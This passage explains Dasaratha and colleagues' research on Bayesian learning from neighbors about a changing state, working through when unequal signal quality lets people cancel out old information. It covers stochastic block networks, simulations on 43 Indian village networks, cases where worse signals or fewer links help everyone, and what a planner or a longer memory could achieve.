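Dasaratha and colleagues show that unequal signals restore learning on a broad class of random networks called stochastic block models. Each person has one of finitely many network types, such as a profession or a village district. The probability that one person observes another depends only on their types, and links form independently. Some types can have many more links than others, and people can link mostly to their own type. Signal variances also take finitely many values, and each type contains a fixed share of people with each value.

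A model of this class satisfies signal diversity if everyone has a positive probability of linking to some network type that contains at least two different signal variances. Both variances must occur within one type because people of the same type make nearly the same forecast. If all doctors had a signal variance of 2, all engineers had a signal variance of 3, and the two professions watched different people, someone observing both could not assume that their confounds were the same. The published condition is weaker than the earlier version's, which required at least two variances in every network type.

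By Theorem 1 of the article, any such model has a constant C such that, as the number of people n grows, the probability approaches 1 that the network has an equilibrium in which everyone's aggregation error is at most C/n. The result is probabilistic only because the network is random, and a person might by chance have no neighbors. The link probabilities stay fixed, so each person's number of neighbors is proportional to n. The errors therefore shrink as fast as they could under any rules, apart from the constant. The constant can be very large when the signal variances are close together, as the examples of 60 and 3,400 show.

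The proof relies on the fact that, in large random networks, two people who observe different neighbors are still almost equally exposed to everyone else's information from two periods ago. Suppose each of 10,000 people observes any other with probability 0.1. Two people then have about 1,000 neighbors each but share only about 100. There are also about 100 two-step routes from any one person to any other, give or take 10, through someone whom the first observes and who observes the second. With a million people, there are about 10,000 such routes, give or take 100.

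The argument then proceeds in these steps:

1. With probability close to 1, the numbers of neighbors and of two-step routes are all close to what the types predict.
2. Suppose that all social signals are already very accurate, with errors of order 1/n, and that the covariances of those errors depend almost entirely on people's types. The best weights on neighbors' estimates then also depend almost entirely on types.
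3. Each person observes many neighbors of two signal variances within one network type, and those neighbors have similar social signals. The subtraction works, so the next cohort's errors are again of order 1/n, with the same constant.
4. One round of updating can make people of the same type somewhat less alike, because their direct neighborhoods differ. After a second round, the two-step routes have made them alike again.
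5. Two rounds of updating therefore take the whole set of covariance tables described in step 2 back into itself, and a fixed-point theorem provides an equilibrium with accurate learning.

Step 4 is the difficult step because the best weights could in principle change a lot in response to small irregularities in the network. Most of the article's appendix consists of bounds that rule this out.

The printed version of step 5 has a small gap. Brouwer's theorem directly gives a pattern of covariances that repeats every second period. To get one that repeats every period, Dasaratha and colleagues apply the theorem to a larger set, made up of the original set and everything one round of updating produces from it. The theorem requires a convex set, and they do not show that this one is convex. The economic conclusion hardly depends on this, because learning would also be accurate in every period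 of a two-period cycle.

Networks can also be sparser. If the number of neighbors grows like √n instead of n, two-step routes are no longer regular, but three-step routes are. Dasaratha and colleagues say their proof extends to neighborhoods that grow like any positive power of n if one counts long enough routes. The aggregation error then shrinks in proportion to that power.

### Which equilibrium, and who knows what

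Theorem 1 proves that an equilibrium with good learning exists, but it does not rule out others in which people learn badly. The version of the model with a starting date partly addresses this concern, because it has a single outcome on every network.

Dasaratha and colleagues show in the online appendix that learning is also good in this outcome. Under signal diversity, with probability approaching 1, everyone's aggregation error is below C/n in every period after the first. The second cohort does well because it observes raw signals. By steps 2 to 4 above, each later cohort is then accurate too, and this argument needs no fixed-point theorem. The third cohort therefore does as well as the second, whereas with equal signals only the second cohort of a large complete network learned so well. Even if the model without a starting date has other equilibria with bad learning, a society that begins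 with private signals alone never reaches them.

All this requires agents to know which of their neighbors have good signals. According to the earlier version of the article, a rough indication is enough, such as a neighbor's training or job title. Suppose the label "precise" or "imprecise" is correct three times in four and the groups are equally large. Each labeled group is then a mixture of the two true groups, so the labeled groups' weights differ by half as much as the true groups' weights. In the two-group formula, D falls to a quarter of its former value, and an agent needs about four times as many neighbors to do equally well.

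Two signal variances are enough because the model is linear and normal, so a single number, the common forecast, sums up all the old information. In the earlier version, Dasaratha and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that if it took several numbers to describe what people believed about the past, an observer would have more unknowns to solve for and would generally need more kinds of neighbors.

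### Why different positions are a poor substitute

People with equal signals may still rely on the past to different degrees, because some are better connected than others. With σ² = 2, someone who knows last period's state exactly gives her forecast a weight of 2/3. Someone whose forecast has an error variance of 1.392, as in the large complete network, gives it a weight of 0.59. An observer who saw many people of both kinds could use the same subtraction as before.

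The difference in weights exists only because the second person learns worse than the first. If everyone learned well, every forecast error would be close to 1 and every weight on the forecast close to 2/3, leaving the observer almost no difference to learn from. Unequal signal variances keep the weights different, because someone with a variance of 3 relies on the past more than someone with a variance of 2 even when both know the past perfectly.

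Theorem 2 of the article applies to any sequence of networks in which all private signals have the same variance and memory lasts a fixed number of periods. Let d be a number that grows along the sequence, such that nobody observes, or is observed by, more than d people. Then for every constant C, a share of the population that does not shrink to zero has an aggregation error above C/d. So no network lets almost everyone learn at the rate that people with unequal signals achieve.

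Dasaratha and colleagues prove this by contradiction. For memory of one period, suppose that almost everyone reached an error of C/d. The weights they put on their forecasts would then differ by at most order 1/d, so each estimate would miss almost the same share of the latest change in the state, about 2/3 when σ² = 2. To learn well, an observer would have to combine these estimates so that the missing shares cancelled while her weights still summed to 1. Since the shares are nearly identical, she could do so only with huge positive weights on some neighbors and huge negative weights on others, which would amplify private noise. If the absolute values of her weights on at most d neighbors sum to S, the noise variance is at least a constant times S²/d. S would have to grow without limit as d grows, so the noise alone would exceed C/d.

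An observer cannot instead rely on the few neighbors who learn badly and therefore use different weights. If almost everyone learns well, some well-informed person has very few such neighbors, and a small group's estimates are too noisy. A longer memory does not help either. It lets an agent subtract one period's estimates from another's, but the oldest estimates she sees depend on a still older state, whose influence she cannot remove.

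The same steps give a more concrete bound on how well everyone can learn at once, although the article does not state it. Suppose memory is one period and nobody's aggregation error exceeds some small ε. People's weights on their forecasts then differ by at most a multiple of ε, so the weights needed for the subtraction are of order 1/ε and the noise is at least of order 1/(ε²d). This noise cannot exceed ε, so ε cannot shrink faster than 1 divided by the cube root of d. With σ² = 2 and ρ = 0.9, somebody's aggregation error is at least 0.095 if nobody has more than 1,000 neighbors, and at least about 0.013 if nobody has more than a million. An agent who observed 1,000 isolated people would have an error of 0.002, and one who observed a million would have an error of 0.000002.

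The qualification "almost everyone" matters because unequal positions can help a majority learn at the expense of a minority. Suppose one percent of the population observes nobody and publishes raw signals, and everyone else has d neighbors, of whom one percent come from this group. By averaging those neighbors' signals, the other 99 percent get an error of at most 200/d when σ² = 2, so they learn at the best possible rate. This is consistent with Theorem 2 because the isolated one percent remain badly informed however large the society becomes.

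Theorem 2 covers far more networks than Proposition 2, but its conclusion is weaker. Under Proposition 2, every agent's aggregation error stays above a fixed positive number, while Theorem 2 allows the errors to go to zero as neighborhoods grow, but only more slowly than 1/d. Nobody has shown whether everyone's error can go to zero in networks where all agents have the same signal variance.

There is some evidence that differences in position do not help at all in ordinary random networks. The earlier version considers networks in which each pair of people is linked with the same fixed probability, signals are equally good and memory lasts one period. Dasaratha and colleagues find that, with probability approaching 1, such a network has an equilibrium in which estimates are as bad as in the large complete network. People in the network have different neighbors and different numbers of neighbors,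 but nearly identical exposure to older information. The result does not rule out a better equilibrium on the same network. The published article replaces this result with the more general Theorem 2.

### Forty-three villages

Real networks are finite, and they aren't random in the way Theorem 1 assumes. To see whether signal diversity matters in smaller and less regular networks, Dasaratha and colleagues computed equilibria on the social networks of 43 villages in rural India. The networks come from a survey that Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues used to study the spread of microfinance. They average 212 members, and the average member has 19 neighbors. In the simulation, two people observe each other if either reported a relationship with the other.

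They set the persistence to 0.9 and compared two cases. In one, everyone's signal variance is 2. In the other, half of the villagers, chosen at random, have a variance of 3 and the rest a variance of 1.5. The average precision is 1/2 in both cases, so the same amount of information enters the village each period. (The appendix says that this also keeps the average payoff of isolated people constant, which is not quite right, since their average error variance would rise from 2 to 2.25.)

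The average aggregation error was 0.555 with equal signals and 0.470 with unequal signals. Dasaratha and colleagues compared this change with the differences between villages. When signals are equal, villages differ only in the shape of their networks, and the standard deviation of their average errors is 0.013. Unequal signals reduced the error by 6.5 of these standard deviations. Even the village with the most favorable network learned much worse with equal signals than a typical village did with unequal ones.

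The improvement is still modest next to what the theory predicts for large networks. Under the two-group formula, the same change in signals would reduce the aggregation error from 0.503 to 0.342 in a complete network of 19 people, about twice the improvement in the villages. One likely reason is that a villager's neighbors watch different people and so do not share a single forecast, which makes the subtraction less exact. Some villagers also have only a few neighbors and can do little averaging.

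The simulation also confirms that the benefit grows gradually as the signals become more unequal. Dasaratha and colleagues raised the worse signal's variance from 2 to 4 in small steps and improved the other signal to keep the average precision constant. Very small differences barely changed the average error. When the worse signal's variance reached 3, the error had fallen about halfway to its level under the most unequal signals they tried.

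In an earlier exercise on the same villages, Dasaratha and colleagues gave signals with a variance of 2 to the 92 percent of villagers with electricity and signals with a variance of 5 to the rest, assuming that households without electricity have less access to outside information. In the vast majority of villages, the median villager with electricity made more precise estimates than when everyone's signal had a variance of 2. A footnote in the published article still mentions electricity, but the final simulation assigns the signals at random.

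In both exercises, only the networks come from data. Nobody measured how good the villagers' information was, what changing quantity they were trying to estimate, or how they weighted each other's opinions. The results therefore describe how fully rational agents would learn on networks of realistic size and shape if their signals differed by the assumed amounts.

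## Why better signals can leave everyone worse off

An observer can subtract old information from her neighbors' estimates only if those estimates contain it in different proportions. A better signal changes the proportions in its owner's estimate, which may make that estimate harder to tell apart from everyone else's. Dasaratha and colleagues prove in Corollary 1 that the resulting harm to learning can outweigh the extra precision. For some network and signal variances, raising one agent's signal variance is a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. In their example everybody gains, including the agent whose signal got worse. The result doesn't depend on a choice among equilibria, because the network has only one equilibrium both before and after the change.

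### What an uninformed agent contributes

The proof starts from a complete network of n people with equal signal variances σ², where nobody can separate the private signals from the common forecast. Suppose one person's signal becomes pure noise and everyone knows it. She puts no weight on the signal, so the estimate she publishes is the common forecast, which is exactly the confound in everyone else's estimates.

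A member of the next cohort sees n − 1 estimates of the form

w × private signal + (1 − w) × common forecast

together with one estimate that is the common forecast itself. She subtracts 1 − w times the uninformed estimate from each of the others, divides by w, and has recovered every private signal from last period. The forecast is also useful, as a further reading of the same state with error variance K. Its error is independent of the signals' errors, so the precisions add up:

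1/κ² = (n − 1)/σ² + 1/K

As n grows, κ² goes to zero and K goes to 1. The informed people's error variance V falls to 1/(1 + 1/σ²), the lowest anyone with their signals could achieve. The uninformed agent has only the forecast, so her V equals K and approaches 1. Whether she gains depends on her V in the original network. In their online appendix, Dasaratha and colleagues choose signals noisy enough that V is above 1 in that network, so she gains along with the rest. By continuity, the argument also works if her signal has a very large but finite variance.

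The effect doesn't need a huge population. Take 20 people with σ² = 4 and ρ = 0.9:

| | Forecast error K | V of the agent in question | V of the other 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All signals have variance 4 | 1.691 | 1.189 | 1.189 |
| One agent has no useful signal | 1.144 | 1.144 | 0.890 |

The other nineteen gain a lot and she gains a little. They benefit because she publishes an estimate that contains no new information. To estimate last period's state, each of them gives the nineteen informed estimates a total weight of 3.80 and hers a weight of −2.80. If she left the network instead, the other nineteen would again have equal signals, and their V would go back to about 1.189.

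We can measure how much information is lost to the confound by comparing the crowd with a single person who remembers all her own past signals. When all 20 people have equally good signals, they forecast as well as one such person who receives about 2.3 signals a period. When one of the 20 has no signal, they forecast as well as one who receives 19 a period, so the group is using all the remaining signals.

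The table also shows that giving one person a better signal can leave everyone worse off. When one person in a group of 20 goes from having no information of her own to having a signal as good as her colleagues', her equilibrium error variance rises from 1.144 to 1.189, and theirs rises from 0.890 to 1.189.

### When the uninformed agent gains too

With 10 people instead of 20, removing one person's signal no longer helps everyone. When all 10 have signals with a variance of 4, each has a V of 1.197. If one person loses her signal, the other nine improve to 0.962, but her V worsens to 1.266 because nine signals a period are too few for the forecast to replace her own information. With σ² = 4, she gains only in networks of 15 or more people.

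The minimum size depends strongly on signal quality. If σ² = 10, six people are enough, because each signal carries little information and the equal-signal equilibrium is worse. If σ² = 3, it takes about 110 people. If σ² = 2, as in most of the earlier examples, no network is large enough, because she starts at about 0.82 in a large network and cannot get below 1 without a signal.

The exact boundary for very large networks follows from the equations already given. Without a signal, her V is 1 in the limit. So she gains if her V in the equal-signal equilibrium was above 1, which means

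1/σ² + 1/K < 1, or σ² > K/(K − 1)

Here K itself depends on σ². To find the boundary, note that the large-network aggregation error σ⁴K/(K + σ²)² equals V²/K. At the boundary V is 1, so κ² = 1/K. Putting this into K = 1 + ρ²κ² gives K² − K − ρ² = 0, and therefore

K = (1 + √(1 + 4ρ²)) / 2

With ρ = 0.9, K is about 1.530 and the signal variance must exceed 2.89. With ρ = 1, K is the golden ratio, about 1.618, and the threshold is its square, about 2.62. The threshold rises to 5.83 with ρ = 0.5, because equal signals do less harm when the state is less persistent.

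Her signal also has to be almost entirely useless. This table shows what happens in the network of 20 as her signal variance rises while everyone else's stays at 4:

| Her signal variance | Her V | V of the other 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.189 | 1.189 |
| 20 | 1.356 | 1.066 |
| 100 | 1.214 | 0.940 |
| 1,000 | 1.152 | 0.895 |
| no limit | 1.144 | 0.890 |

As her signal's variance rises, her colleagues gain at every step, but she is worse off until it passes about 170, more than forty times theirs. A moderately bad signal still adds private noise to her estimate, and her colleagues' large negative weight on that estimate multiplies the noise. She has also already lost most of her own information. Corollary 1 shows that a worse signal can help everyone, but in a network of this size the signal has to be far worse.

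### Why she would still accept the signal

Equilibria describe a society after everyone has adjusted, and the harm from an improved signal takes time to appear. Suppose the 20 people are in the equilibrium where one position has no useful signal. Then that position starts receiving a signal with variance 4 each period, and everyone knows this.

The agent who first gets the signal benefits from using it. She observes last period's estimates, which still include her predecessor's uninformed one, so her forecast is as good as before and her V falls from 1.144 to 0.890. The next cohort sees 20 equally mixed estimates and can no longer remove the confound, so everyone in it has a V of 1.127. This is much worse for the other nineteen positions, but the position with the new signal is still slightly better off than it was without one. Its third occupant has a V of 1.177, which is worse than the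 1.144 she would have had if nobody had provided the signal, and later occupants settle at 1.189.

To go the other way, the agent in one position would have to give up her signal in the equal-signal equilibrium. Her own V would rise from 1.189 to 1.691, since her neighbors' estimates are still confounded. Her immediate successor would already be at 1.152 and the other nineteen at 0.894. An agent who cares only about her own accuracy would never do this, although every later generation would benefit. An additional signal can do harm only by changing the estimates that later agents see.

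### Direct gains and lost contrasts

The precision of an estimate, 1/V, is the sum of 1/σ² and 1/K. A better signal raises 1/σ² for its owner. It also changes K, because it changes how well observers can tell new information from old. In a complete network everyone has the same forecast, so 1/K changes by the same amount for everyone. For people other than the signal's owner, this is the only change in precision.

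In the example of 20 people, the new signal directly adds 0.25 to its owner's precision. But the precision of everybody's forecast falls from 0.874 to 0.591, a loss of 0.283. Her net loss is therefore 0.033, while her colleagues lose the full 0.283.

Forecast precision always lies between 0 and 1, which limits how much anyone can lose from a worse forecast. *Bayesian Social Learning in a Dynamic Environment* (Dasaratha, Golub and Hak, 2018) uses this limit to show that, on any network, an agent whose own signal gains at least 1 in precision must end up better off. An uninformed person who receives a signal with a variance of 1 or less therefore always benefits in the end. The argument doesn't rule out losses for her neighbors, who get no better signal of their own to make up for a worse forecast.

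The two effects are easier to follow when many people's signals improve at once. The article uses a complete network of 600 people with ρ = 0.9, in which half (group A) have a signal variance of 2, and varies the signal variance of the other half (group B). The two-group formula of the previous section gives these values:

| B's signal variance | Forecast error K | V in group A | V in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
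| 4 | 1.030 | 0.680 | 0.819 |
| 3 | 1.068 | 0.696 | 0.788 |
| 2.5 | 1.152 | 0.731 | 0.789 |
| 2.1 | 1.367 | 0.812 | 0.828 |
| 2 | 1.392 | 0.821 | 0.821 |
| 1.5 | 1.085 | 0.703 | 0.630 |

Group A's signals stay the same throughout the table, but its error variance rises by a fifth as the noise variance of B's signals falls from 4 to 2. B's error variance first falls, then rises, and ends slightly higher than it began, at 0.8209 compared with 0.8193. All 600 people are therefore worse off after the 300 in B double the precision of their signals.

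When B's variance falls from 4 to 3, group B gains and group A loses a little. B's signal precision rises by 0.083, while forecast precision falls by only 0.034. The forecast loss is small because the two groups are so different at 4 that observers remove nearly all of the confound, and at 3 they still remove most of it.

When B's noise variance falls from 3 to 2, the precision of B's signal rises by 0.167, but forecast precision falls by 0.218. Both groups are worse off because the subtraction stops working in this range, and the lost contrast outweighs the direct gain from B's better signal.

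When the signals are almost equally good, the direct gain from a better signal again outweighs the loss of contrast. B's V is highest at a signal variance of about 2.1, so improving the signal from there to 2 helps B. As the previous section showed, 600 people can make little use of the contrast between 2 and 2.1, so losing it does little harm. The benefit of a contrast depends on the square of the difference in weights, whereas the direct gain is proportional to the improvement. This final range is narrower in a larger network.

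Once B's variance falls below 2, the two effects work in the same direction. At 1.5, B's signals are better and the groups differ again, with A now less precise. B's signal precision rises by 0.167, and forecast precision rises by 0.204. Group A improves from 0.821 to 0.703, although its own signals are unchanged.

Dasaratha, Golub and Hak (2019), in *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State*, a working version of the article, plot A's error variance against B's signal variance for networks of 200, 400 and 600 people. In all three networks, A's error variance is highest when A's and B's signal variances are equal. They conclude that diversity is in a sense more important than precision, because giving everyone better signals can hurt if it makes the signals alike.

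The claim holds even when everyone's signal improves. In the network of 600, when the groups' signals have variances of 2 and 3, the groups' V values are 0.696 and 0.788. If all 600 people instead get signals with variance 1.95, everyone's V rises to 0.809.

In a complete network of any size where everyone's signals are equally good, improving them all equally lowers V, because a lower σ² reduces both the signal error and the forecast error. Better information hurts in this model only if it changes the relative quality of people's signals.

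The damage is greatest when signals are noisy and the state is persistent, which is also when equal signals do the most harm. In addition, even a large proportional improvement in a noisy signal adds little precision, so the direct gain is small. In a very large network with ρ = 0.9, suppose half the people have a signal variance of 10 and the other half 20. Everyone can work out last period's state, and V is 0.909 for the first group and 0.952 for the second. If the second group's signal variance falls to 10, V rises to 1.80 for everyone.

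These comparisons all use the complete network, where a single forecast connects everybody. On other networks, a better signal affects different people's forecasts differently, and the accounting isn't as simple.

The 2018 version nevertheless proves the same kind of reversal on a network that is far from complete. One central agent has no signal and observes a large group. Each member of the group observes the central agent and one outside expert, who has a very precise signal and observes nobody. The group members have equal and very noisy signals, so they mostly repeat the expert's last estimate. The central agent receives the expert's information two periods late, and her error variance stays near or above 1 + ρ², or 1.81 at ρ = 0.9, however many people she observes.

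If one member of the group loses her signal, her estimate becomes a mixture of only the expert's and the central agent's earlier estimates. All the other members use those two in the same relative proportions, so the central agent can use the uninformed estimate to remove that mixture from theirs and recover their private signals. With a large enough group, the central agent's error variance falls almost to 1. Every group member observes her and benefits from her better estimates. Even the member who lost her signal is better off if it was poor enough. The expert's accuracy doesn't change, because she observes nobody. Dasaratha and colleagues use this example to show that the structure of the network can cause the harm, not just people's short memories.

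### Cutting a link

Adding a connection can also do harm. A person who observes one more neighbor has more information, and if nobody else's behavior changed, she could only gain. But she will put some weight on what she sees, which changes what the people who observe her can learn from her estimate.

Dasaratha and colleagues found a network of five agents in which adding one link hurts all five. The persistence is 0.95. Agents 1 and 2 have a signal variance of 20, and agents 3, 4 and 5 have nearly useless signals with a variance of 1,000. Links are mutual, and nobody observes her own position. Agents 1 and 2 are linked to everyone, agent 3 is linked to agent 4, and at first agent 5 has no links except to 1 and 2. They compute V with this network, then with a link between 4 and 5 added, and then with all possible links:

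| Network | Agents 1 and 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No link between 4 and 5 | 3.154 | 3.469 | 3.469 | 3.491 |
| Link between 4 and 5 | 3.214 | 3.527 | 3.528 | 3.528 |
| All links | 3.214 | 3.527 | 3.527 | 3.527 |

(The sentence that introduces these results in the 2018 text has the comparison backwards, but the numbers and the rest of the discussion agree that the sparser network is better.)

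In the first network, agent 5 plays the same role as the uninformed person in the complete network. Her own signal is almost worthless, so her estimate is little more than a combination of what agents 1 and 2 estimated the period before. Agents 1 and 2 can subtract that combination from the other estimates they see. Once agent 5 also observes agent 4, her estimate includes some of agent 4's past estimates too, so agents 1 and 2 can remove the old information less accurately. Their estimates get worse, and so do everyone else's, because everyone relies on them.

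Cutting the link therefore helps all five agents, including 4 and 5, who each lose a source. The differences are between 1 and 2 percent, far smaller than the effects of changing signals in the earlier examples. The calculation shows that more communication can be a Pareto loss, but not how often this happens or whether the losses can be large.

### Specialists and generalists

So far, a Pareto improvement has required making someone less well informed. An organization that tracks more than one quantity can create the same differences in signal quality by dividing up its expertise. Dasaratha and colleagues consider people who learn about two independent changing quantities, such as employees of a consultancy that follows both customer demand and the cost of materials. Everyone publishes an estimate of each. If all employees are equally good at both subjects, they may learn badly about both.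 If half are better at one subject and half at the other, everyone can observe two kinds of signal about each subject, and the organization can learn well about both.

The 600-person example illustrates the size of this effect. Suppose demand and costs both have a persistence of 0.9, and every employee has a signal variance of 2 for each. Everyone's V is then 0.821 on both subjects. Now suppose half of the employees neglect demand and the other half neglect costs, which raises each person's signal variance on the neglected subject from 2 to 4. Although nobody's signals improve, each employee's V falls to 0.680 on the subject she still follows closely and to 0.819 on the one she neglects.

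Dasaratha and colleagues mention familiar reasons to specialize, such as technical efficiency or easier provision of incentives, but their own reason is that specialists' estimates are easier for colleagues to interpret. A comparison that holds total information fixed isolates this effect. Each specialist has a signal variance of 1.5 on her own subject and 3 on the other, so the average precision on each subject is 1/2, the same as for generalists. If everybody simply knew last period's states, specialists would do slightly worse overall, with error variances on the two subjects that sum to 1.350 instead of 1.333. In the 600-person equilibrium, the sum is 1.371 for specialists and 1.642 for generalists, so the specialists' whole advantage comes from their colleagues' estimates being easier to interpret.

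Specialization has this effect only if it differs across people. If all 600 concentrate on demand, again no one has a better signal than anyone else about either demand or costs. Employees also have to know who specializes in what and be willing to put negative weight on the estimates of colleagues outside their field.

Individual employees have a reason to undo the arrangement. In the version where each person neglects one subject, her V on that subject is 0.819. If one employee alone brings her signal variance on it back from 4 to 2, she hardly affects anyone else's learning in a network of 600, and her V falls to about 0.680. An employee who considers only her own accuracy would therefore become a generalist if she gave up nothing by doing so. If all of them do this, everyone's V is 0.821 on both subjects.

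## Would a planner or a better memory fix it?

A large network with equal signals contains the information people need, so the loss must come from the weights they choose or from how little their successors can remember. We can test the first explanation by letting a planner set everyone's weights, and the second by giving agents longer memories.

### What an agent's weights do to other people

An agent chooses the weights that minimize her own error and ignores how those weights affect what others can learn from her estimate. Economists call this kind of side effect an informational externality. To see how large it is, suppose an agent departs slightly from her best estimate. She publishes a mixture with a share 1 − ε of that estimate and a share ε of her private signal. At the best weights, the error of her signal has covariance V with the error of her estimate, so the variance of the mixture's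 error is exactly

V + ε²(σ² − V)

In the large complete network with σ² = 2 and ρ = 0.9, V is 0.821. With ε = 0.1, her error variance rises by 0.012, or about 1.4 percent. But the covariance between her error and anyone else's falls by a tenth, because the extra noise from her private signal is unrelated to other people's errors. Observers can't average this covariance away, so they gain when it falls. Her loss is proportional to ε² and their gain is proportional to ε, so a small enough shift always does more good than harm. She still won't make it, because she doesn't benefit from it.

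Dasaratha and colleagues generalize this in Proposition 4 of the article. For any strongly connected network in which somebody has more than one neighbor, and any equilibrium in which all weights are positive, some other set of fixed weights eventually gives everyone a lower error variance.

In the proof, the occupants of one position put slightly more weight on their own signals from now on, and everyone else keeps the old weights. Someone who observes this position along with another neighbor now averages two less correlated estimates, so her error falls by an amount proportional to ε. Since all weights are positive, lower variances and covariances of the errors in the estimates a person observes can only reduce that person's own error. The network is strongly connected, so the improvement reaches everyone after a finite number of periods, including the occupants of the position that changed,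 for whom it outweighs the cost of the change if ε is small.

The argument breaks down if someone puts negative weight on a neighbor. She relies on that neighbor's error being correlated with the others' errors, so a lower covariance could hurt her. Dasaratha and colleagues believe that the same force operates in networks with some anti-imitation, but they have not proved it.

Proposition 4 compares long-run outcomes, but the generation that makes the change may be worse off. If everyone in the large complete network shifts with ε = 0.1, the first cohort's V rises from 0.821 to 0.833. V then falls to 0.812 for the second cohort and settles at 0.805 for later ones.

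### The best common rule

Frongillo and colleagues found the same inefficiency on complete networks in 2011. They compared best replies with fixed rules in which everyone puts the same constant weight on their own signal and divides the rest equally among last period's estimates. For a random walk with signal variances of 1, best replies give a V of 0.5858 with two people and 0.5550 with infinitely many. Fixed rules with slightly higher weights on private signals, 0.604 and 0.591 respectively, lower V to 0.5847 and 0.5502, so everyone would be better off if everyone followed them. The researchers conjecture that the same holds for any group of two or more. Someone learning alone can't improve on their best reply, because nobody else learns from their estimates.

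These gains are less than 1 percent, but they grow when signals are noisy. In a very large complete network, a common weight w gives K = 1/(1 − ρ²(1 − w)²). Minimizing V over w gives the middle row of this table, where the numbers in parentheses are the weights on private signals.

| Rule in a very large complete network | V at σ² = 2, ρ = 0.9 | V at σ² = 100, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.821 (0.41) | 6.94 (0.07) |
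| Best common weight | 0.805 (0.46) | 4.79 (0.14) |
| If last period's state were known | 0.667 (0.33) | 0.990 (0.01) |

With very noisy signals, a common rule removes almost a third of the error. But V is still nearly five times what it would be if people knew last period's state. Trusting private signals more makes the estimates respond faster to changes in the state, but observers still can't separate new information from old.

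### Telling people to differ

A planner who can treat people differently does much better. Dasaratha and colleagues show this for the complete network with equal signals in Proposition OA3 of the online appendix. Someone who knew last period's state would put a weight of 1/(1 + σ²) on her private signal. The planner tells half the people to put slightly more weight than this on their signals and the other half slightly less. The next cohort can then subtract out the common forecast, just as if the signals themselves had differed. With suitable weights, everyone's aggregation error falls below any positive target if the network is large enough.

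The planner has to choose how far apart to set the weights. If each group's weight moves by δ, its members lose about (σ² + 1)δ² in accuracy. The subtraction adds noise proportional to 1/(δ²n), so a larger population allows a smaller δ.

With 600 people, σ² = 2 and ρ = 0.9, a δ of about 0.065 is close to the best choice. One group puts a weight of 0.398 on its signals and the other 0.268. The next cohort estimates last period's state as about 5.2 times the first group's average minus 4.2 times the second's. The aggregation error falls from 0.485 to 0.040. V is 0.691 in the first group and 0.697 in the second, compared with 0.821 in equilibrium, so both groups are better off. With equal signals, the planner does about as well as group A did in equilibrium when the other half of the network had a signal variance of 3.

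Dasaratha and colleagues compute the planner's best weights for 600 people when half have a signal variance of 2 and the other half's variance changes. The planner minimizes the sum of everyone's error variances, and the weights may depend only on a person's group. People learn very well under these weights, and differences in signal variance have only a small effect.

A planner who could single out individuals would do even better on average. She could order one of the 600 agents to ignore their signal and publish only the common forecast, as the uninformed agent in the previous section had to. The other 599 would recover every private signal and have a V of 0.668. But the agent who ignored their signal would have a V of 1.003, worse than their 0.821 in equilibrium. Splitting the population into halves gives a higher total V, but leaves nobody worse off than in equilibrium.

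None of these arrangements would last if people were free to choose. Under the planner's two-group rule, everyone's forecast has an error variance of 1.033, and each person's best reply is to put a weight of 0.34 on her own signal. This would lower her V to 0.681 and hardly affect anyone else. If everyone in one cohort does so, the two groups become identical, and the next cohort's V is 0.811 even if it also chooses its best weights. After that, V returns to 0.821.

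### Positive weights and the planner's result

Frongillo and colleagues also prove that no fixed rule with positive weights on other people's estimates can bring everyone's error variance to the level that knowing last period's state would allow, however large the complete network. This doesn't contradict the planner's result, because the planner's rule uses negative weights.

Positive weights can't cancel old information, as explained in the section on unequal signals. With such weights and σ² = 2, about 4/9 of each estimate near the limit would come from information at least two periods old, which would add at least (4/9)², or about 0.2, to its error variance. The planner's rule cancels most of this share. With 600 people, the two groups put weights of 0.602 and 0.732 on the common forecast, so the old forecast's share of the next cohort's social signal is 5.2 × 0.602 − 4.2 × 0.732, or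 about 0.06.

Frongillo and colleagues say that their theorem also covers the long-run outcome of best replies. This is true if all signals are equally good, because the best replies then have positive weights. If signal variances differ, best replies can include negative weights, so the theorem does not apply.

Planners have the same advantage in some other models of social learning. In *Stationary social learning in a changing environment* (2022), agents see a sample of other people's actions and then decide whether to pay for information about a changing state. Under a wide range of conditions, equilibrium welfare stays below its maximum even if the state almost never changes, but a planner who chose everyone's strategy could come close to that maximum. In *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning* (2026), the state is fixed and has two possible values. A planner who can dictate strategies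 achieves efficient learning for a broad class of signals, so the remaining obstacle is incentives.

The planner's advantage isn't established in every setting, though. *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks* (2021) studies people who keep observing each other's choices while the state stays fixed. It cites a result that a planner can speed up learning by having people overweight their own signals, but leaves open whether any planner could make a complete network learn faster than a single person alone.

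### Remembering one number

People who choose their own weights can also learn well if they remember the right thing. In another model by Frongillo and colleagues, each agent keeps one number from one period to the next, her last social signal. Multiplied by ρ, it is the forecast that everybody in a complete network used last period. An agent who has this number can do the following:

1. Subtract the forecast's known share from each estimate she sees, which leaves that person's private signal multiplied by a known weight.
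2. Combine all the recovered signals with the old forecast to get a new social signal.
3. Combine the new social signal with her own private signal to make her estimate, and keep the new social signal for the next period.

Frongillo and colleagues prove that this is optimal on a complete network, with each agent learning as much as if she had seen everyone's private signals from all earlier periods. In the model with a new agent in each period, each agent would have to pass the number on to the next agent in her position.

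The gain is large even in small groups. With σ² = 2 and ρ = 0.9, the two versions compare as follows:

| People | V with last period's estimates only | V with one remembered number |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.874 | 0.852 |
| 4 | 0.847 | 0.785 |
| 10 | 0.831 | 0.725 |
| 100 | 0.822 | 0.674 |

An agent could also work out the old forecast if she saw her own position's last private signal, because her position's last estimate is a mixture of that signal and the common forecast in known proportions. In the earlier version of the article, Dasaratha and colleagues assume that agents don't see past private signals, even those at their own position, and say their main results are robust to changing this assumption. But on a complete network with equal signals, seeing just her own position's last signal would remove the confound.

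The method needs an accurate record. In a very large network with σ² = 2 and ρ = 0.9, suppose one agent's remembered number is off by 0.01. She subtracts the wrong forecast, and her next social signal is off by 0.018 in the opposite direction. If she keeps applying the rule, the error grows by a factor of 1.8 each period and reaches about 3.6 after ten periods. The factor is close to ρσ² in a large network, so errors shrink over time if ρσ² is below 1. An agent who knew her record might be wrong would rely on it less, but then she would no longer remove the whole confound.

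### Seeing further back

In the article, memory means something else. An agent with memory m sees her neighbors' estimates from the last m periods, but nobody hands her a forecast. Suppose that in a very large complete network everyone has m = 1 except one person, who sees two periods. The average estimate last period was

w × last period's state + (1 − w) × ρ × the average estimate one period earlier

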